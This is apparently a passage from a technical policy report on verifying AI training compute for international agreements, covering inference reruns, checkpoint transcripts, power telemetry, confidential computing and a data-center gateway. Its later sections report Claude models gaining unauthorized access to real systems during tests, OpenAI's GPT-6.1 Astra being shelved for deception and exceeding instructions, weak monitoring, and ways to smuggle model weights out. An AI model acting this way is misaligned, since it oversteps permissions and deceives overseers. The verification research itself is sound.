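The verifier can check declared inference by rerunning a random sample of prompts and comparing the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether any differences are harmless rounding or signs of a different model, lower precision or other settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much honest inference varies on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, with the aim of detecting someone smuggling a model's weights out inside ordinary answers.

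Inference is easier to repeat than training because small errors don't build up in the weights. Baker and colleagues think an operator can repeat it exactly by recording its random seeds, rerunning whole batches of prompts and using whole-number arithmetic. They estimate that storing the prompts would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of inference, although many users would not want a company to keep their prompts. A matching rerun shows that the declared model can produce the answer, but not how many times the operator ran the model. A party could claim the same work twice to hide hours it spent on training, unless the verifier checked for duplicates.

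### The difficulty with reinforcement learning

Committing to the data in advance works for pre-training because the developer has the whole dataset before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the data consists largely of the model's own attempts at tasks, which depend on its weights as it trains, so nobody can list them or fix their order beforehand. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to this kind of training, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. Su and colleagues' method covers training after the main run, but it also requires a dataset published in advance.

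A developer could therefore select or alter the attempts to push the weights in a direction it chooses. This gap matters because reinforcement learning can be a large part of a model's training. In the earlier example, 60 days of it took nearly a fifth of the combined compute for the main run and reinforcement learning.

Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was produced. The developer could commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds. The verifier would then load a checkpoint, have the model repeat some of its attempts at the tasks, and check whether the results match the transcript. This would combine the methods for rerunning training and inference. Nobody has shown that it would stop a determined cheater, and attempts that involve a live website or another outside service may be impossible to repeat.

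### What it would cost

The costs fall into three parts: pauses while chips save snapshots, storage for the transcript, and computing for the reruns.

Pauses slow training because chips that train a model together have to wait for one another. If 10,000 chips each paused to save a snapshot every ten days on average, one of them would pause about every 86 seconds. The run would lose 1.2 percent of its time if each pause held up the whole cluster for one second, and nearly 12 percent if each held it up for ten. Shavit notes that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent.

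Saving more checkpoints takes more storage but makes each segment between them quicker to rerun. The weights of the 540-billion-parameter model take up about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each, and the running values that a rerun also needs could multiply that several times. If the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints, the weights alone fill 1.1 petabytes, and each segment is a thousandth of the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP run. Rerunning 22 segments on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, at the original 45 percent utilization, would take about 20 days. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would reduce that to two days but require 11 petabytes for the weights.

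Developers could store less evidence. Su and colleagues had the trainer keep evidence only once every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with keeping it at every step, and they still caught every attack they tried. Their checks added 14.3 percent to the computing needed for training, not counting the initial work of measuring how much results differ when the trainer is honest. Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer delete most checkpoints during the run, after the verifier has chosen which segments to keep. This saves space, but the trainer learns some of the verifier's choices before the run is over.

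The verifier also needs chips similar to the developer's. Shavit suggests building a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip, which would mean at least one for Nvidia's chips and another for Huawei's.

### Rules that only a transcript can support

A cap on training compute doesn't strictly need a transcript if the verifier can rely on chip counts and logs. Rules about what went into a model, or what it can do, are different:

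| Rule | Chip registry | Compute declaration | Data-center log | Training transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute must stay under a cap | Enough only if the party has too few chips to exceed it | States the total | Shows the chip-hours available | Lets the verifier confirm the total |
| The model must not train on certain data | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Contains the data |
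| Reinforcement learning must not exceed a set share of training steps | No evidence | No reliable evidence | At most an indication | Contains the code and steps |
| The model must not exceed a set test score | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Contains the weights to test |

A compute declaration could describe the training data, as the European Commission recommends in some cases, but the verifier would have to trust the developer's description. Logs and power readings can show that chips were training a model, but not whether the data was medical textbooks or computer viruses.

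Under a rule on test scores, a developer might hand over a weaker model for testing than the one it trained. The transcript and snapshots help expose this by linking the tested weights to the work the chips did. Shavit also describes rules that combine several properties. For example, if a model used more than a certain amount of compute to learn programming through reinforcement learning, it might have to stay below a set score on an agreed test.

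Others have proposed using training transcripts outside arms control, to check that developers follow rules on data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a public trust that would license training data to AI developers and use proof of learning to check that they hadn't trained on anything else.

Transcripts are better evidence of how much training a developer did than of exactly what data it used. A developer that exceeds a compute cap by a wide margin has to do a great deal of undeclared work, which random reruns are likely to find. But a small set of dangerous data might fit into a single segment. If the verifier reran 22 of 1,000 segments at random, it would have a 2.2 percent chance of choosing that one.

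## What the records reveal about size, capability and safety

Someone who knows how developers train models could learn much more from the four kinds of record than whether a party kept to its limit. The records contain some of this information directly, such as the address of a chip. The reader would have to infer the rest, for example by estimating a model's size from its training compute.

| Record | Compliance use | Inference about scale | Inference about trajectory | Safety-relevant detail |
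|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows how large a run the party could attempt | The largest model the party could train in a given time | New deliveries suggest when a larger run will start | Almost none |
| Compute declaration | Gives the total to compare with the cap | A range for the numbers of parameters and training tokens | Several declarations give a growth rate | Whether safety duties that depend on compute apply |
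| Data-center log | Accounts for the chip-hours | The number of chips on each job, and so a ceiling on the model's size | Dates of runs, failed runs and models the developer hasn't released | Pauses and restarts; if jobs have labels, time spent on data filtering, safety training and tests |
| Training transcript | Lets the verifier confirm that the run happened as declared | The exact size | Training methods that a rival could copy | The data, the tasks and scoring in reinforcement learning, and weights to test |

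### Working back from a total to a model

A rival that knows only a model's training compute can estimate its size by running the architecture formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, backwards. The formula leaves both the parameters (P) and the training tokens (D) unknown, so the rival also has to guess r, the number of tokens per parameter. Replacing D with r × P and solving for P gives:

P ≈ √(C ÷ (6 × r))

DeepMind researchers found in 2022, in work on a model named Chinchilla, that a fixed amount of compute produced the best language model at about 20 tokens per parameter. But many developers train a smaller model on more data than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. For the running example of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the guess makes a large difference:

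| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 540 billion | 10.8 trillion |
| 40 | 380 billion | 15 trillion |
| 100 | 240 billion | 24 trillion |
| 200 | 170 billion | 34 trillion |

For a given amount of compute, estimated model size varies with the inverse square root of the ratio of training tokens to parameters, so a tenfold error in the ratio changes the estimate only about threefold. Meta published the figures needed to test this method on Llama 3.1. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 tokens per parameter. A rival who knew only the compute would have estimated 560 billion parameters by assuming 20 tokens per parameter, or 180 billion by assuming 200. The true size falls within this wide range.

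Errors in the declared total matter less. If the developer's figure is accurate only to within 30 percent, as the EU guidelines allow, the estimate at 20 tokens per parameter ranges from about 470 billion to 650 billion parameters. In the earlier example, the total rises to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP when the developer counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A rival who mistook that for the main run alone would estimate 665 billion parameters instead of 540 billion. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula estimates only the active ones, and the whole model might be ten times larger.

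A data-center log can narrow the range, because a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Suppose the log shows that H100s always serve users in groups of 16. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group has 1,280, enough for at most 640 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the chips worked in groups of eight, the limit would be 320 billion, which would rule out the 540-billion-parameter model but not the 170-billion one. Storing each parameter in one byte would double both limits, so the rival would also need to know how many bytes the model uses per parameter.

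Together, the declaration and the log also reveal the developer's utilization, 45 percent in the example, which competitors would very much like to know.

### Forecasting the next model

Declared totals for several existing models can help a rival forecast the next one. Suppose a developer declares 2.2 × 10^24, 8.8 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for three models a year apart. The totals quadruple each year, so if that trend continued, the next would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed and utilization in the example, one chip supplies about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so training the next model in that time would require about 40,000 chips.

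The rival could then watch the chip registry. If 40,000 new chips arrived at one of the developer's sites in March, the rival could be much more confident in its forecast. It could also use run dates from the logs to estimate the release date. If earlier runs started two months after the chips arrived, lasted three months and led to a release three months later, the rival could expect the new model around November.

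The forecast could easily be wrong. The developer might use the chips for inference or rent them to someone else. Faster chips would also change the calculation.

A cap would make the series of totals less useful. If an agreement set a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the leading developers would probably all declare totals slightly below it. Their models could still improve and differ from one another because of better methods and data, which a total doesn't show. A rival would have to look at other records, such as the number of runs each developer completed.

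Records would reveal the most about models that outsiders can't use. A government can test a released model itself, but developers also keep some models internal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers one that it calls only "Model 2". If Anthropic had to declare every large training run, a verifier would learn when the company trained such a model and roughly how much compute it used, possibly long before the public knew the model existed.

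### What logs and transcripts show about how a developer worked

Training logs record some events that matter for safety. OpenAI disclosed that in 2026 it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

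A log could confirm a pause like this. If all 10,000 chips in the running example stopped for two weeks, 3.4 million chip-hours would be missing, about 16 percent of what the 90-day run used. But a network failure or a batch of corrupted data would leave the same gap. A transcript would also show which checkpoint the run resumed from and whether the developer had changed the data or settings, but the developer would still have to explain why the run paused.

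Logs can also show roughly how much reinforcement learning a developer did, although chip-hours are a misleading measure. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning took 40 percent of the combined chip-hours but supplied only 18 percent of the FLOP, because utilization was lower. Without the utilization figures, someone reading the log would overestimate its share of the compute more than twofold. A transcript would give the actual share, along with the tasks and the program that scored the model's attempts. The scoring program may be the most safety-relevant item, since it determines which behavior the developer rewarded.

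Developers sometimes filter dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, out of their training data. One way is to run a small model over all the text first. Processing 12 trillion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model, at 2 operations per parameter per token, takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 30 percent utilization that is about 22,000 chip-hours, or 0.1 percent of the main run. The job would be too small to notice in a compute total but might appear in a detailed log. If the training transcript then contained only 10.8 trillion tokens, not counting repeats, an analyst could work out that the developer had discarded a tenth of the data. To learn whether the discarded text was dangerous or just badly written, the analyst would need the filter or the original data.

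The computing spent on safety training is an even less reliable sign of safety, because it is a poor measure of effort and doesn't measure whether the training worked. Suppose a log shows a job labeled "safety" that ran on 1,000 chips for three days. That is 72,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the 36 million that the main run and reinforcement learning used together. This small share wouldn't prove that the developer neglected safety. Some effective methods need little computing, and much of the work may take place inside ordinary reinforcement learning, where the same run rewards a model both for solving a problem and for being honest about how it did so. A developer could also run a large, useless job under the same label to look responsible.

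### Why finer sensors expose more of a model's design

Physical measurements, such as a chip's power draw, can reveal a model's design without access to the developer's files. A model computes in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The layers place different demands on the chip's arithmetic units and memory, so power draw rises and falls as the work moves through them. A fast meter can capture this repeating pattern, and an analyst might use it to estimate the number and size of the layers. A slower meter averages over many layers and shows little more than how hard the chip is working.

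Suppose one training step takes a second and passes through 100 layers forward and then backward. Each pass through a layer takes about 5 milliseconds on average. A meter that takes two readings a second, the minimum for detecting training in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, could barely track the steps and could not distinguish the layers. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp attached to an H200 took 10 million readings a second, or about 50,000 for each pass through a layer. Real training is less orderly than this example because developers split layers among chips and overlap calculation with communication.

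Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around the power cables of the chip running it. Their own once-a-second telemetry contains no weights, training data or settings, so they describe it as privacy-preserving. But one of its nine readings is the amount of memory in use, which would put a ceiling on the model's size if added up across a cluster. More frequent readings can help a verifier recognize disguised training, so negotiators would have to decide how much of a model's design to expose for better detection. Technical protections could limit who sees the raw readings.

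### How well compute predicts capability

A rival that worked out a model's size and training compute would still know only roughly what the model could do. Shavit describes total training compute as an indicator of capability. As developers use more compute, a model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. But a small drop in average error might leave performance on one task unchanged and let the model do another for the first time.

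Shavit wrote in 2023 that scaling laws couldn't yet reliably predict a model's practical abilities. The problem remained in August 2026, when Anthropic listed among the limitations of its risk report the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Better methods are a large source of error in judging capability from compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, a developer would need only an eighth as much compute after two years. A rival comparing totals from 2024 and 2026 would have to correct for this, but the right correction could plausibly be anywhere from about threefold to 28-fold.

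Even models from the same year can be hard to rank by capability from their training compute alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of its tests.

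Reinforcement learning adds another error. Compute declarations may combine it with pre-training in one total, but an operation used for one doesn't improve a model as much as an operation used for the other. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable, so ranking the two models by total compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had concentrated on later training, such as reinforcement learning, where additional compute was bringing larger gains at the time.

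More detailed information may not show how fast a developer is advancing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It knew far more than a rival with only compute totals would. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite unsure about it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

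Compute is still useful for comparing developers when the difference is large. If one developer uses 100 times as much compute as another in the same year, the other's better methods probably won't make up the difference. When the totals are as close as 3.5 × 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ranking by compute is little better than guessing.

### What a safety assessment needs

Anthropic's risk report shows how little of a safety assessment rests on compute. Much of the report concerns misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, and supports this with eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior in general and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Another is that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from milder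 or less general forms.

Compute records would help check only a small part of this argument. Anthropic considers whether the training process could have produced hidden misalignment, and a training transcript would document that process. But Anthropic also relies on tests of the finished models, experience with earlier models and the quality of its monitoring.

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the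 public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A verifier could have had complete records of the company's chip-hours and FLOP without seeing those examples.

Evaluators can measure abilities directly, so they don't need a compute total to support a conclusion that depends so much on limited abilities. METR (2026) drew on such a measurement in an earlier review, which covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR used its own estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete about half the time. It also used preliminary results from unreleased tests and nonpublic material from Anthropic.

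Even direct evidence can leave room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

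Some of the most important evidence comes from reading what models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record a model's words and actions rather than its training. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up among them. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as serious.

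These tests would look like ordinary inference in a data-center log. Network records might have been more useful because they could have shown traffic leaving a test that was supposed to be offline, but only if the tests ran in a monitored building and someone knew which traffic belonged to them.

Even all this material wouldn't guarantee a reliable answer. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model trustworthy or just taught it to do well on the tests.

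### A model that failed its alignment tests

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a model can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

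OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

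A compute declaration for GPT-6.1 Astra would have shown whether OpenAI had stayed under a cap. The total would have been the same if the model had passed both evaluations, because it counts operations regardless of whether they teach a model to hide its mistakes or admit them.

A rival that saw in the logs that a large run had finished, with no release afterward, might have guessed that something had gone wrong. But a disappointing model or a change of business plans would have looked the same. A transcript contains the weights, so a verifier could have used it to repeat OpenAI's tests. The verifier would then have been assessing safety, and would have had to decide how much deception was too much.

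Testing can also reveal dangerous abilities. In August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the safeguards it had added for GPT-6 Astra and similar models included encrypting checkpoints, monitoring everything the models did and requiring an alignment evaluation before internal use. A log might show that such an evaluation took place, but not whether it was good.

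### How much outsiders already know

The harm from disclosing a record depends partly on what outsiders can already estimate. For Microsoft or Google, a registry would mostly replace Epoch AI's fairly good estimate with an exact chip count and add addresses and delivery dates. It would reveal much more about Chinese companies, whose chips Koopmanschap and Barten could count only as a group.

A training compute total by itself may reveal less than developers fear. Suppose outsiders can estimate a secret total only to within a factor of three either way. Because the size formula takes a square root, their estimate of the parameter count would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either way. Publishing the exact total would remove that uncertainty, but outsiders would still have to guess the number of tokens per parameter. If that number could be anywhere from 20 to 200, the possible parameter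 counts would still span a roughly threefold range. Outsiders would not need to guess if the declaration also listed parameters and tokens.

On the whole, these examples support the view of Baker and colleagues that ownership data is less sensitive than usage data. A registry shows what a party could do, while logs and transcripts show what it did and how. Ownership data is still somewhat sensitive, because delivery dates help rivals forecast the next model and a government under export controls may want to hide its chip count. Usage records vary greatly in how much they reveal. A log that lists only chip-hours reveals much less than one that labels every experiment, and a transcript reveals far more than either.

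Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Transcripts pose the greatest danger because a rival that stole one would have the finished model and detailed instructions for making another, while a rival that learned a training total could only make a better forecast. Shavit notes that a model's weights can be copied without detection and run on consumer chips, which his monitoring system deliberately excludes. A leak from the verifier could therefore spread a dangerous model that inspectors could not track.

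## How records can be checked without being read

A verifier can check a training transcript without keeping a copy of it or letting its staff read it. The developer keeps the transcript files but sends the verifier hashes of them during training, so the developer can't change the files later without being caught. The verifier then chooses some of the files, and the developer loads them into a closed set of computers. The verifier learns only whether the files passed an agreed test.

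### One check from start to finish

Suppose the training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier examples is subject to a cap of 5 × 10^25, and the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints. As it saves each one, it runs the checkpoint and the data and settings that led to it through a hash function. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, so the 1,000 hashes take up 32 kilobytes, while the weights alone take up about 1.1 petabytes. Changing one digit in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A verifier that holds the hashes therefore has to trust the hash function, but not the developer, to be sure that any files it later checks are unchanged. It still can't tell from the hashes whether the records are true, because a developer can hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one.

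The developer has to trust that nobody can work out a file's contents from its hash. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but someone could guess the contents. If the developer hashed only its compute total, to two significant digits, there would be about 360 possible values between 10^24 and 10^28, and the verifier could hash all of them and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and disclose that number only inside the closed computers.

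After training, the verifier challenges a sample of the records, perhaps 22 of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints. If the developer could predict which segments would be chosen, it could falsify the others. The developer may also fear that the verifier will pick the segments that contain the developer's best ideas. A coin-flip protocol addresses both problems. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them to select the segments. Neither side can steer the result, as long as the agreement treats a refusal to reveal a number as a failed check. But a random draw doesn't let the verifier follow up a tip about a particular week of training, so an agreement might also allow a few targeted challenges.

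The developer then loads the chosen segments into a trusted cluster, which hashes them again to check that the new hashes match the earlier ones. This is the riskiest step for the developer, because the files include its model. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the developer controls the room around them. The developer's guards can block radio signals, watch the screens and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Each side therefore has to trust mainly its own people. Someone could still bribe a guard, but developers already run that risk in their own data centers.

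Next, the cluster reruns the segments and checks the declared total against the cap. The developer would like to read the test program in advance, but the verifier may want to keep some tests secret so the developer can't prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest the developer could approve an outer program that restricts every test. For example, it might let a test run the model but not read individual weights. The developer would have to trust those restrictions, and the verifier would have to trust that its tests still work under them.

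Fixed software is the easiest kind of test to approve, but it can't investigate unexpected findings as human inspectors can. Human inspectors, however, would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues also suggest AI auditors, whose memory the parties could wipe afterward.

Finally, a single "pass" or "fail" leaves the cluster. The verifier has to trust that the result came from the agreed program. The developer has to trust that nothing else left with it, and its guards can check the outgoing message. A "fail" doesn't show what went wrong, so the parties might agree to release a little more information. Identifying one faulty segment among 1,000 would reveal about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers.

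### Trusted clusters, secure chips and mathematical proofs

The parties could also use mathematical proofs or security features in the chips to run such a check without a specially guarded building.

| Method | Largest relevant demonstration | Approximate cost | What keeps the records secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | Only a proposal as of 2025 | $30 million for 1,000 chips, plus the building and staff | Guards, a shielded room and control over what leaves |
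| Confidential computing | Tests of a commercial Gemini model on one H100 | Under 5% more computing | Encryption by the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Single steps of light fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the original computing | Mathematics |

#### Trusted clusters

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building trusted clusters as an open task but did not say what one would cost. Elsewhere in the paper they priced an H100 at $30,000, so the chips for a 1,000-chip cluster would cost $30 million. In the earlier example, a cluster of that size took about 20 days to rerun 22 segments of a run that had used 10,000 chips for 90 days. A trusted cluster could therefore check a frontier training run at a small fraction of the run's cost, but the two sides would first have to agree on where to put the cluster and who would guard it.

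#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on the chip to keep files secret from the data center's operator. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages. When a protected session starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the data in its memory. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes, called an attestation. Both parties compare these hashes with those of the software they agreed to run, and send their files only if they match.

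The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In place of their real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes on one H100. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the code, even though they were all on the same call.

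In an August 2026 pilot that used real secrets, Google DeepMind let two outside organizations test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The two were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American nonprofit that works on verifying AI. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

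The extra computing is no longer much of an obstacle. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an Nvidia figure of under 5 percent overhead for the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports negligible overhead for running language models on the newer H200. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

They also acknowledge gaps in the Gemini pilot's security. Google kept some of its code proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to check its hash, and a Google service verified the attestation. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but a treaty verifier probably couldn't, because Google owned the model, the data center and the verification service.

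Even without those gaps, the protection depends on the data center's operator and the chip's manufacturer not working together against a user. Companies are often willing to assume they won't. Chinese inspectors checking an American model on American chips in an American data center would have to consider whether the US government could order both companies to cooperate.

Both pilots tested finished models on a single chip and did not check training records. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 540-billion-parameter model in the running example would fill the memory of 14 H100s, and rerunning its training would take more chips. Ansari considers confidential computing better suited to limited checks on one chip than to whole frontier training runs. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the industry also lacks a common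 standard for attestations from different makers' chips, which an agreement covering both Nvidia and Huawei chips would need.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the calculation on its own machines and produces a short proof that the result follows from files it has already committed to. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the files.

To make the proof, the developer first computes a short fingerprint of the weights, similar to a hash, which commits it to those weights. It then rewrites the model's arithmetic as a large set of equations in whole numbers. The verifier asks for values at random points, and a developer whose equations don't hold will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. One common technique can check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of questions. The developer can often derive the random questions from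 a hash of its own earlier messages, so it can produce the whole proof without the verifier's involvement.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system that proves steps of light fine-tuning, in which training changes only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, proving each step on one A100 chip took 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

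If the same ratio applied to the running example, proving the whole run would take 10 million chips for 90 days. That is about half the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026. Proving only 22 of the 1,000 segments would still take 22 times as much computing as the original run.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shortens proving time by proving something much narrower. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor picks the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the model scored on those texts. Adding up measurements of the main operations gives a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof contains no information about the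 training. The proof could therefore help verify a limit on test scores, but not a cap on training compute.

Proofs that a model produced a given output are improving quickly. An earlier system that Xia and colleagues list took more than 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 2.6 tokens a second. A newer commercial system reaches 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. The two used different chips and settings, so the comparison is rough. Proofs of training would have to improve much more than this before a verifier could use them on frontier models.

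### A gateway that hashes a data center's traffic

All three methods check files that the developer chose to declare. In the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that would commit a developer to everything that passes in or out of a data center.

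The gateway would sit between the outside connection and the AI chips, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. Internet messages contain technical fields, such as reference numbers, in which someone could hide information. The gateway would overwrite these fields with random numbers from a coin-flip protocol and release messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals little. It would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would store the contents in case the verifier later challenged them.

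Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, would give the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The developer could confirm that the verifier received only correct hashes, but couldn't use the splitter to alter what was sent. Other splitters would let the verifier check the developer's parts of the device.

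If the verifier challenged a hash, the developer would send the matching prompts and answers to a secure verification cluster. The cluster would rerun the model and rebuild the original messages to see whether they produced the same hash.

The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as for rerun training segments. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random challenges give the verifier a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. This holds whether the traffic produces a million records or a trillion. If only 0.01 percent were false, the verifier would need about 32,000 challenges for the same chance of detection.

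But a small share of the traffic can contain something important. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 chips might send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. A model of 1.1 terabytes would be about a millionth of that. If the developer sent the model out disguised as ordinary answers, 3,200 challenges spread over the year would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding any part of it. Raising that chance to 96 percent would take almost 4 million challenges.

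The gateway also wouldn't detect a secret training run whose results stayed inside the building. It is meant to stop a developer from getting the results out. Cankaya and colleagues leave several other tasks to separate systems:

- rerunning the challenged work and deciding whether the rules allowed it
- finding undeclared data centers
- guarding the building against hidden cables and radio links
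- limiting unverifiable information, such as chip temperatures, in permitted messages

They focus on data centers that answer users' prompts, and they haven't yet built or tested the gateway. The largest remaining weakness they identify is that a model's outputs can vary slightly for innocent reasons, and someone could use that variation to hide information. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would largely prevent this.

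### How "pass" and "fail" can reveal a secret number

Even a single "pass" or "fail" gives the verifier some information, and the answers add up if it can choose a new threshold each time. Suppose the verifier knows only that a developer's training total lies between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP. It first asks whether the total is below 10^26, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Each answer halves the remaining range on that scale, and the verifier puts its next threshold in the middle of what is left. If the true total is 3.5 × 10^25, the range narrows quickly:

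| Answers received | Where the total must lie (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 to 10^28 |
| 1 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 3.49 × 10^25 to 3.52 × 10^25 |

After n answers, the top of the remaining range divided by the bottom is:

F = R^(1 ÷ 2^n)

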